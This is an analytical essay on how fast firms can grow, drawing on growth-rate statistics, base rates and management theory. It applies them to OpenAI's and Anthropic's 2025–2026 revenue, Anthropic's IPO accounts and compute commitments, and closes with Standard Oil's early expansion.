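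Actual growth rates have even fatter tails. In a large sample of listed US companies, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) found in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* that about one yearly change in 1,000 multiplied or divided sales by more than 150. Many of these firms presumably had very low sales before the rise or after the fall. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021) found a strong skew towards rapid growth in American and Chinese data, but deviations from the growth its model predicted for each company fitted the tent shape well.

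Moran and colleagues adjusted growth for each firm's usual volatility and still found fat tails, even among large firms. This suggests that the fat tails don't come only from mixing stable large firms with volatile small ones. A firm's history of steady growth is therefore weaker evidence against a sudden jump or collapse than it would be if the firm's growth followed a bell curve.

### Larger firms vary less

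Stanley and colleagues also found that the spread of growth rates narrows as firms get larger. Amaral and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of growth rates is proportional to sales raised to the power −0.20, with an error of about 0.03 in the exponent. The standard deviation among firms with 100 times the sales is about 40% as large, since 100^(−0.2) is 0.40.

The next table assumes that growth rates have a tent-shaped distribution with an average of zero, and a standard deviation of 40% for firms with $10 million in sales. The last column shows how the spread would fall with size if a large firm were a collection of equal, independent small ones. Their good and bad years would then mostly cancel out, and the spread would be proportional to sales raised to the power −0.5.

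| Sales | Standard deviation of yearly growth | Chance of doubling in a year | Standard deviation with equal, independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% | 1 in 23 | 40% |
| $1 billion | 16% | 1 in 940 | 4% |
| $100 billion | 6.3% | 1 in 10 million | 0.4% |

Average growth is the same in every row, but the chance of doubling falls almost to zero. So very fast growth can be rare among large firms even if their average growth is no lower than that of small firms.

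The table's bottom row understates the chance of rapid growth. Moran and colleagues confirmed the exponent of about 0.20 but found that the spread falls more slowly among the very largest companies. The formula behind the table gives a firm with $28 billion in sales a 1 in 320,000 chance of doubling them in a year, but Nvidia, the chip designer, doubled its sales two years in a row starting from about that level.

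The spread of growth rates may decline only slowly with firm size because a large firm often depends on a few of its parts. If a company has ten equal divisions that grow independently, each with a standard deviation of 30% in its growth rate, the standard deviation for the whole company is 9.5%. If one division brings in 80% of sales, the company's standard deviation rises to 24%. A large company that depends on one product can therefore grow or shrink almost like a small one. Moran and colleagues examined models built on this idea and found that they don't fully match the data, partly because they predict too many highly volatile firms. Stanley and colleagues suggested that, since the pattern holds for makers of very different goods, growth might depend more on forms of organisation that all firms share than on how they produce things.

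### Five-year growth since 1950

In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) measured how often large US public companies kept growing fast from 1950 to 2024, which yearly figures don't show. They wanted to assess OpenAI's projection that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or by 108% a year.

The comparison covers every five-year period in which a company began with sales of $2–5 billion in 2024 dollars, a total of 18,897 observations. Average growth was 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6%, and no company reached 108%. For companies starting with sales of $8–12 billion, the average was 5.7% and the standard deviation was 9.6%.

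The 18,897 observations come from only 2,229 companies, so they contain less independent information than their number suggests. A company that stayed within the sales range could start a new five-year period every year, and consecutive periods share four years of growth. When an event has never occurred in N independent trials, 3/N is a common cautious upper estimate of its probability. This gives 0.016% with 18,897 trials and 0.13% with 2,229, which is still low but about eight times higher.

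Mauboussin and Callahan describe OpenAI's projected growth of 108% a year as roughly 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 7.0% with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. Under a normal curve, the chance of a result at least that high is about 1 in a billion trillion. However, they warn in a note that growth rates are not normally distributed. In their data, around 19 cases, or about 0.1% of observations, had growth of 55–60% a year, while a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would predict 0.05 cases.

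A tent-shaped curve raises the chance of reaching 108% to about 1 in 1.4 million. Even this is probably too low, because the curve predicts only about eight cases of growth between 55% and 60%. No formula fitted to ordinary companies can reliably give the odds of growth so far outside the data. The more useful result is that none of these companies had reached 108%.

Mauboussin and Callahan suggest starting with the base rate and revising it as results come in. They cite ChatGPT's rapid adoption and OpenAI's first-year sales growth of about 250% as reasons to raise the odds. But they calculate that OpenAI would still have to grow 72.7% a year from 2025 to reach its projected $200 billion in sales in 2030. No company starting with at least $6.5 billion in sales had managed that in more than 16,400 observations.

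### Inflation, reference classes and mergers

After readers asked whether a different comparison would change the result, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) tried several in *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*. In data extended to 2025, adjusting for inflation lowered average annual growth for firms with $2–5 billion in sales from 6.9% to 3.7%. The spread of growth rates was nearly as wide as before, so OpenAI's projection remained far outside it.

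They also narrowed the sample by industry.

| Firms with $2–5 billion in sales | Observations | Average growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3% |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| Software only | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7% |

A subset of companies can have a higher share of fast growers than the full sample. Mauboussin and Callahan object to narrowing the sample in the hope of finding better odds, and attribute this hope to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a specific event is more likely than a broader one that includes it. They are right that no subset can contain a faster company than the full sample does. But if 20 of 19,264 observations exceeded some growth rate and five of those were among the 350 for software, the share would be 0.1% overall and 1.4% for software. The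 wider spread among software firms suggests that such differences are real, although a sample of 350 is too small to measure rare events well.

Base rates also change over time. The standard deviation of inflation-adjusted growth rose from 5.4% in the 1950s to 12.6% in the 1990s, then fell to 10.2% in the 2010s. An estimate of the odds of extreme growth based only on the 1950s would have been much too low for the internet boom.

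AOL, the fastest-growing company in the sample, grew by 103% a year from 1997 to 2001 because it merged with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own. In most of the 25 fastest cases, growth came mainly from mergers and acquisitions. The companies in the cases from this century, including Alphabet, Block and Tesla, grew more through their own operations. A firm can become large by buying other companies, as Standard Oil did in the nineteenth century, without having to win each customer. Such purchases add nothing to total sales in the economy, but they can still concentrate economic power.

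These samples leave out private companies and firms outside the United States. They also omit companies that disappeared before completing five years, so they undercount failures.

### The fastest revenue growth on record

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (October 2025) looks for record cases instead of base rates, and excludes growth that came mainly from mergers. It found four US companies in the past fifty years that went from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, which was the fastest. Google, Uber and Cheniere reported revenues of $6–8 billion at the end of these periods, so the thresholds seem to be in inflation-adjusted dollars.

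Going from $10 billion to $100 billion took much longer. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did it in five years, from 2019 to 2024, averaging 58% growth a year, compared with 39% for a firm that takes seven years. Anthropic may soon beat ByteDance's record, since its revenue run rate rose from under $10 billion to about $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

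Epoch AI had no comprehensive database of company revenue, so its researcher asked three AI models for examples, checked some of the answers by hand and invited readers to send in cases he had missed. This method is good at finding famous companies but could easily overlook a private or foreign one. The thresholds are also arbitrary. Nvidia took eight years to get from one to the other, but nearly all of the increase came in two of those years, when revenue slightly more than doubled each year.

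Besides Nvidia, Epoch AI found only two companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a year when starting from over $10 billion: Gilead Sciences in 2014, after it launched a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere in 2022, when gas prices jumped. The table uses companies' reported revenue to show what happened to the fast growers later.

| Company | Fast growth | Later revenue |
|---|---|---|
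| Google | $0.4 billion in 2002 to $6.1 billion in 2005 | $350 billion in 2024 (as Alphabet) |
| Uber | $0.5 billion in 2014 to $7.9 billion in 2017 | $44 billion in 2024 |
| Gilead | $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 | $33 billion in 2015, then $22 billion by 2018 |
| Moderna | $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021 | $3.2 billion in 2024 |
| Cheniere | $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 | $16 billion in 2024 |
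| Nvidia | $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later | Over $200 billion in the year to January 2026 |

The three companies whose revenue fell back had depended on a pandemic, a price spike or a drug that patients no longer needed once it cured them. Google, Uber and Nvidia sold something that buyers kept needing more of. The size of a revenue jump alone would not have separated the two groups, since Moderna had the largest jump and its revenue still fell back.

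### Markets, money and rivals

Part of any slowdown is statistical. The firms that grow fastest in a given year tend to have also had good luck, which seldom repeats. Moderna, for example, grew because of a pandemic and could not expect another. But even a firm that performs equally well every year will face obstacles that get larger as it grows.

One limit on growth is saturation. A firm with 2% of a market that doubles its sales every year, while the market grows by 10%, would have the entire market after six and a half years. After that, it could grow no faster than its customers' spending unless it entered another market. Gilead reached this limit early because each patient it cured was one fewer to treat. A Newswise chart of about 30,000 listed US companies between 1950 and 2009 shows sales growing relatively steeply at first and levelling off as firms mature. Saturation could explain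 this pattern, but so could other obstacles.

AI companies may still be far from this limit. Epoch AI roughly estimated what OpenAI could earn if its products made people 10% more productive at all tasks that can be done remotely. Such tasks might account for 20% of the $110 trillion world economy, so the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year. OpenAI might collect a tenth of that, or $220 billion a year. Each of these percentages is a guess, and more capable systems would raise the total.

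A firm must also spend money on growth before the extra sales arrive. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in yearly sales keeps 10% as profit and must spend $2 on equipment for every additional dollar of yearly sales. Its $1 billion profit pays for growth of 5%. To double its sales, it needs $20 billion, of which $19 billion must come from lenders or investors, and the next doubling will cost $40 billion. A software firm with a 30% margin that needs only 20 cents per additional dollar could pay for growth of 150% from its own profits. Mauboussin and Callahan report that companies with more intangible assets, such as software and brands, grow faster on average, and that their growth rates vary more. This is consistent with the idea that firms needing less capital can grow faster, although such companies also differ in what they sell.

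Leading AI companies sell software but need equipment on an industrial scale. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion. Investors may supply such sums as long as they expect growth to continue, but a disappointing year could cut off the money needed for the following year. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year up to August 2025. OpenAI's building plans depended on that growth continuing.

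High profits also attract rivals. After AbbVie launched a competing hepatitis C treatment, Gilead had to offer large discounts, so it earned less from each patient while the number of patients was falling. A firm can try to discourage rivals by announcing so much new capacity that nobody else expects to profit. Mauboussin and Callahan think this might explain some of the roughly 15 infrastructure deals that OpenAI announced in 2025. They also cite strategy professor Michael Porter's warning that the tactic is risky because the firm commits its money before it knows how large demand will be. If rivals build anyway, every firm has to sell into an oversupplied market, as telephone and internet companies did around 2000.

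### Training managers

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm could grow only so fast, even with unlimited demand and capital. Its experienced managers have to plan any expansion and absorb the people hired for it. A firm can recruit able managers from outside, but they don't yet know its customers, its methods or each other. They learn by working with the existing managers, who have less time for everything else while they teach.

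Suppose a firm has 100 experienced managers who can spend a fifth of their time on training, and each new manager takes up a quarter of one experienced manager's time for a year. The firm can train 80 new managers in the first year. If it needs managers in proportion to its size, it can grow by 80% a year. It could hire 200 new managers instead, but most of them would be poorly prepared to run their departments, let alone train others the following year.

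Penrose's argument implies a limit on how fast a firm can grow, but not on how large it can become. At 80% a year, the firm would still grow tenfold in just under four years. The limit also depends on how long training takes. If newcomers needed only six months, the firm could complete two rounds of training a year and more than triple in size annually. It therefore matters whether an enterprise that can copy its AI managers would face any such limit.

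Penrose's argument implies that a firm that has just grown quickly will slow down while it absorbs its new managers. Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, found this pattern in a ten-year panel of Swedish firms. Firms that had grown more through their own operations in one period tended to grow less that way in the next. Firms that had grown by acquisition tended to grow faster through their own operations afterwards, possibly because they had gained experienced staff and new opportunities.

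This evidence is only suggestive. If growth depends partly on luck, it will tend to slow after a good year even when management is not a constraint. And if training managers were the main limit everywhere, reversals should appear consistently, but Amaral and colleagues report mixed results. They do, however, criticise standard models of firms for ignoring the time it takes to build a large organisation.

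### The costs of haste

Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool extended this reasoning beyond managers in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989). Some assets, such as a reputation for quality, dealers' loyalty or a research team's knowledge, are hard to buy ready-made, so firms build them through years of spending and effort. Dierickx and Cool argued that doubling the effort in half the time usually produces less, an effect they called "time compression diseconomies". They gave the example of a student who takes a two-year business degree in one year and learns less, even with twice the teaching.

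Hurrying research can make it more expensive. Suppose that exactly one of three designs will work, nobody knows which, and each test takes a year and costs $10 million. A firm that tests them one at a time and stops when it finds the right one will need two tests on average, which take two years and cost $20 million. A firm that runs all three tests at once will finish in a year, but it will always spend $30 million because it can't use the result of one test to skip the others.

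Vermeulen and Barkema (2002) studied Dutch companies expanding abroad in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope* and found that those that set up foreign subsidiaries faster gained less profit from them. This is a correlation, so the faster pace may not have caused the lower profit. A company might have hurried because it was already falling behind competitors.

Large building projects provide weaker evidence, because their records rarely separate haste from bad planning. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a database of 16,000 projects compiled by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg. Of all these projects, 47.9% stayed within budget, 8.5% were both within budget and on time, and only 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg recommends planning slowly and then building fast, which suggests that the harm from haste depends on which stage a firm rushes. Modular designs tend to do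 better than unique ones, and builders of AI data centres are adopting them. If that works, these builders could work faster with less of the usual harm, but they would still have to wait for chips and electrical power.

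## The revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until October 2026, most revenue figures for the leading AI companies came from press leaks or the companies' own announcements. Anthropic then applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish its accounts. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on 26 October and added its third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines the amendment. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

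Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Those for 2023 to 2025 should be audited, because US securities rules require independent auditors to examine the yearly accounts in such a filing. Rijo reports that the accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited. Run-rate revenue, customer counts and headcount are the company's own measures and do not appear in audited statements.

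### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. The table combines these totals with quarterly figures from Rijo and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtraction.

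| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Yearly growth factor at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | 19 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 9.5 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 4.7 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36 |
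| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

The last column shows how many times larger revenue would be after a full year of growth at that quarter's rate. Anthropic grew at the rates of early 2026 for only two quarters, and no company of this size has kept up such rates. But even at the third quarter's slower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

Growth had also slowed once before. It fell from 109% to 48% during 2025, then nearly tripled in the following quarter. A forecaster who extended the rate from the end of 2025 would have predicted revenue of about $4.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026, well under half of what Anthropic took in. One quarter is therefore too little data to tell whether the slowdown in the third quarter is another pause or the start of a lasting decline in growth.

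Profits have been much less steady than sales. In 2025 Anthropic's operating loss was $8.06 billion, or 176% of its revenue. The loss shrank to 35% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the company made an operating profit of 8% in the second quarter before falling back to a loss of 3% in the third. Anthropic attributes the latest loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes such charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

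The net loss is far larger but is a poor measure of how the business is performing. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a loss of $104 billion over nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss.

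### Sales through cloud companies

Businesses that rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude through the same accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

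An AI company can record such sales gross or net. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, the AI company books $100 of revenue and a $30 cost under gross accounting, or only the $70 it receives under net accounting. Profit is the same either way, but gross revenue is 43% higher. Anthropic uses the gross method. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (June 2026), Futurum Group objected that this inflates Anthropic's revenue figures relative to those of companies that report net.

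The prospectus gives enough detail to estimate the effect of this accounting method. Fees to sales partners, including the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and partnerships was only $120 million in the earlier period, so the 2026 fees must have totalled between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion. Subtracting them lowers first-half revenue by 17%, from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion. Revenue would then have grown about twelvefold over the year instead of fourteenfold. Futurum Group's objection is a good reason to adjust comparisons with other companies, but the accounting method explains very little of Anthropic's growth.

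### OpenAI's reported revenue

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Its revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, and it reportedly took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI reports revenue net of partner fees, and Anthropic's partner fees stayed at 17% of revenue, Anthropic's comparable third-quarter revenue would be about $14 billion. That is still more than OpenAI's, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

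Reports of OpenAI's run rate conflict. On 29 September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year.

The quarterly revenue fits a run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. Revenue of $10 billion in three months implies a run rate of about $40 billion around the middle of August, and the Business Times reported just over $40 billion on 13 August. To reach $50 billion by early October, the run rate had to rise by about a quarter in seven weeks, which is plausible because OpenAI told investors that growth had sped up after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model. To reach $70 billion by 29 September, it would have had to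 rise by about 75% in less than seven weeks. Perhaps Axios's sources were quoting the year-end projection, or counting contracts that customers had signed but not yet begun to pay for. Without accounts from OpenAI, $50 billion is the safer figure for early October.

That figure also implies that OpenAI's growth has been fairly steady. Its run rate was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew about 2.5-fold in nine months. That is equivalent to 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.2-fold.

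| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | $4.6 billion | About $18 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion | About $27 billion |
| Run rate at the end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | $9 billion | About $29 billion |
| Run rate around the end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | $71 billion | About $121 billion |

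The two companies together earned more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Their combined run rate quadrupled in nine months, and Anthropic accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. The totals mix Anthropic's gross figures with OpenAI's, which may be net, so they somewhat overstate what the companies receive. Future combined growth depends increasingly on Anthropic, whose growth rate has varied much more than OpenAI's.

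*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published by Cape Fear Advisors in July 2026, describes an OpenAI income statement with about $34 billion in costs. Nearly half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its owners.

### Why Anthropic's sales surged

Anthropic focused early on training its models to write software, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits this focus with attracting a steady stream of business customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to companies using Claude for software and office work. The prospectus does not break revenue down by task, so both accounts rely on when revenue grew and what customers are known to buy.

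Anthropic's revenue could rise so fast partly because most of it comes from businesses that pay by the token. Asking a chatbot a question uses a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but a coding agent can use millions on one assignment as it reads files, writes a change, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. A customer can therefore increase its spending many times over without hiring anyone or signing a new contract. If Anthropic sold only a fixed monthly licence for each employee, revenue from a customer would stop growing once every employee had one.

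Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The company's revenue over the twelve months to September 2025 was about $2.7 billion. If the ninefold increase applied to all of it, those customers would account for about $24 billion of the $35 billion earned in the latest twelve months, and for two-thirds of the revenue growth. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic's formula may leave out some customers.

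The number of large customers, those that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, also grew, from just over 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026. Many of them were probably smaller customers whose spending had passed the threshold. According to Sacra, a research firm, large customers brought in 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Financial Express reports that more than half of the large customers used both Anthropic's applications and its service for software developers in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

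Anthropic's revenue grew mainly because companies that already had the product used far more of it, whereas in the early spread of ChatGPT new users were arriving every week. The Bass model counts each adopter once, so it would miss most of Anthropic's growth. Firms that have already approved a supplier can quickly increase or cut their spending, and many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

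### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic says that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that amount back raises third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%, so most of the slowdown must have another cause. Lower prices may also have encouraged customers to use more, in which case the net loss of revenue was less than $600 million.

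Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group, and to more than $65 billion in July. That is growth of about 39% a month until late May and 18% a month from then until July. From the end of July to the end of September, it grew by less than 5% a month. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that it then rose 14% in October, from $71 billion to about $81 billion. Anthropic calls the October figure "adjusted", so it may have been calculated slightly differently from the earlier ones. If the figures are comparable, growth slowed sharply for two months and then recovered to a pace that would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

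In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the stall to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's Opus models, concerns about how long the company keeps data from users of its Fable model, and competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer. These are guesses, and two of them fit the dates poorly. OpenAI began releasing Astra only in early September, too late to explain a weak August. And in 2025 Anthropic grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth, the opposite of what a summer lull would produce, although one year is too little to rule out a seasonal effect. Dissatisfaction with the Opus models fits better, since growth recovered after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September.

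Price competition probably contributed. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic, and OpenAI had reduced prices for its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. Large customers are in the best position to demand discounts or switch, and their share of sales did fall. Five customers brought in about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, the top five brought in only 21% in the third quarter, so their share in the first half must have been about 29%. If that share was the same in the first and second quarters, the five largest customers increased their spending by only about 6% in the third quarter, while everyone else increased theirs by more than 60%.

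The supply of computing had a clearer effect on profit than on sales. The company says that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than what it rents under multi-year contracts. It still paid for $5.0 billion of short-term computing, presumably to avoid turning customers away or slowing its research. Subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month figures gives total computing and infrastructure costs of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. It is unclear whether a shortage of chips also held back sales.

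### Which growth records have fallen

Anthropic's revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 2024 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It went from annual revenue below $1 billion to more than $10 billion within two calendar years, faster than Google, Uber or Cheniere. Moderna holds the record, having done it in one year.

Anthropic has in effect also grown faster than Nvidia, Gilead and Cheniere, which roughly doubled their revenue in a year after starting above $10 billion. Anthropic took in $8.9 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, just under that threshold, and then more than three times as much, $28.5 billion, in the next six months.

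ByteDance's five years is still the shortest known time for a firm to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue. Anthropic passed $10 billion in about April 2026, so it has until 2031 to beat this. The $100 billion target is only 23% above its annualized October sales. At 10% growth a quarter, Anthropic would reach $100 billion in yearly revenue around the end of 2027. ByteDance would keep the record only if Anthropic's sales levelled off almost immediately or fell.

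Five-year growth is a harder test. No company in Mauboussin and Callahan's data that started with revenue of $2–5 billion grew by 108% a year for five years. Anthropic entered that range in 2025 with $4.59 billion, and would need about $178 billion in 2030 to have grown that fast. If its sales hold at the October pace until the end of the year, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, and it would then have to grow by 35% a year for four more years to reach the target. That would be unusual for a company of this size, but after its growth in 2026 the target looks much closer than it did a year earlier.

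Businesses multiplied their spending on a new kind of product about twelvefold in a year, and suppliers provided enough computing to serve them. This shows that corporate buying can be fast enough to support such growth. But one year can't show how long such growth lasts or how many companies could achieve it. Anthropic and OpenAI also aren't independent examples, because they sell similar products to overlapping customers and would both suffer if businesses concluded that AI agents cost more than they are worth.

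### The $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic's spending commitments span roughly two decades and include about $121 billion for Google's cloud services and $110 billion for Amazon's. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion that Augment reports Anthropic may pay under agreements without a fixed amount.

Anthropic could cancel about $213.8 billion of the money or would owe it only if certain conditions were met, according to AdValorem's investment note *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). For example, from 2027 the company can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice. It must pay the remaining amount, roughly $680 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

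About $70 billion in payments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, twice what Anthropic earned in the previous twelve. The company expects to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. Its October run rate was $81 billion, so revenue must grow by about 30% to cover these payments, before wages and partners' fees.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its own part of the share sale was worth $79 billion before fees. If sales stopped growing, these funds could cover the gap for years. If sales fell by 83%, as Moderna's did, the funds would last about two and a half years unless the company cancelled contracts. The commitments let Anthropic keep growing, but they also make a fall in sales much more dangerous.

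### People still run the company

Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300, while its revenue over the preceding twelve months grew by about 1,200%. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. Penrose's argument about training managers implies that a firm should have trouble when most of its employees have been there for less than a year. If Anthropic had such trouble, it did not prevent this growth, perhaps because serving more tokens to an existing customer requires few additional managers.

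Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company. But the rise in Anthropic's revenue per employee is a poor measure of what AI labour can do, because other firms do much of the work behind that revenue. Cloud companies handle nearly half of its sales, and suppliers build the chips and most of the data centres. A firm that contracts out such work will report high revenue per employee whatever software it uses.

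People still run Anthropic, even though AI writes most of its code. Its seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. People decide which models to train, what to charge and which contracts to sign. This could change, and Anthropic warns investors that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". So far, its accounts show how fast a company run by people can grow when it sells AI and uses it heavily.

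## How quickly growing firms gain market share and economic power

Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in a year, but a firm's power doesn't necessarily grow as fast as its sales. Its rivals may be growing just as quickly because the whole market is expanding, and its suppliers may take most of the extra income. Customers it gained within a few months can also leave that quickly.

### Measuring a firm's position

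A firm's revenue equals the size of its market times its market share, so if revenue rises sixfold while the market triples, the firm's share doubles. That share depends on how one defines the market. Anthropic, for example, has a large share of spending on AI models but a small share of what businesses spend on all software.

A firm's share of its industry's profit can be very different from its market share. Counterpoint Research estimated that Apple sold 13% of the world's mobile phones in the second quarter of 2021 but earned 75% of the operating profit. Profit is the better guide to economic power, since a firm can use it to buy competitors, build factories or survive a price war.

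A firm's share of world output measures its size relative to the whole economy. World output counts only value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Otherwise, the same steel would be counted once when the mill sells it and again as part of the car. Comparing a firm's revenue with world output therefore overstates its size. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what the firm sold, is usually closer to value added. The company figures in the table come from annual reports, and the figure for world output is the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion for 2025.

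| Firm and year | Revenue | Compared with world output | Gross profit | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | $717 billion | 0.61% | About $360 billion | 0.31% |
| Walmart, year to January 2026 | $713 billion | 0.61% | About $180 billion | 0.15% |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | 0.18% | About $153 billion | 0.13% |

Walmart sells more than three times as much as Nvidia, but most of its revenue goes to the makers of the goods it sells, so the two companies' gross profits are nearly equal. No company's revenue or gross profit reaches 1% of world output. Anthropic's October revenue run rate of $81 billion was about 0.07% of world output, so it would have to grow more than fourteenfold to reach 1%. That would take less than two years at its third-quarter growth rate, or nearly six years at ByteDance's average of 58% a year.

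### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps. It had about 10% of the American market by January 1871 and a third by 1873, according to Epstein, who defends the company's record. By 1879, Rockefeller controlled 90% of the country's refining capacity, according to Columbia Law School's *American Legal History*.

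Epstein also reports that the company's output rose from 1,500 barrels a day in 1870 to 10,000 in 1873. Output grew nearly sevenfold while market share grew a little more than threefold, so the market roughly doubled and the rest of the growth came from a larger share.

Most of that larger share came from buying competitors. Kotani (1999), in *The Merger Movement of the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in Cleveland*, describes how Rockefeller first arranged to absorb his strongest local rival, then raised Standard's capital from $1 million to $2.5 million on 1 January 1872 and turned to the others. According to Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company (extract on PageTutor), three of the five new shareholders were officers and shareholders of railways serving Cleveland. Standard soon owned nearly all of the city's refineries. By Epstein's count, it acquired 21 of 26 other firms, while the Supreme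 Court later wrote that it had acquired all but three or four of 35 or 40 refineries.

The owners had a strong reason to sell. In late 1871, the main railways and a few large refiners planned a scheme called the South Improvement Company. *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane 2012) illustrates the scheme with a nominal freight rate of $2.00 a barrel. A refiner in the scheme would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped and 50 cents on each barrel an independent refiner shipped. If the two shipped equal amounts, the insider would pay a net $1.00 a barrel and the independent $2.00. In return, the insiders would divide their freight among the railways in agreed proportions.

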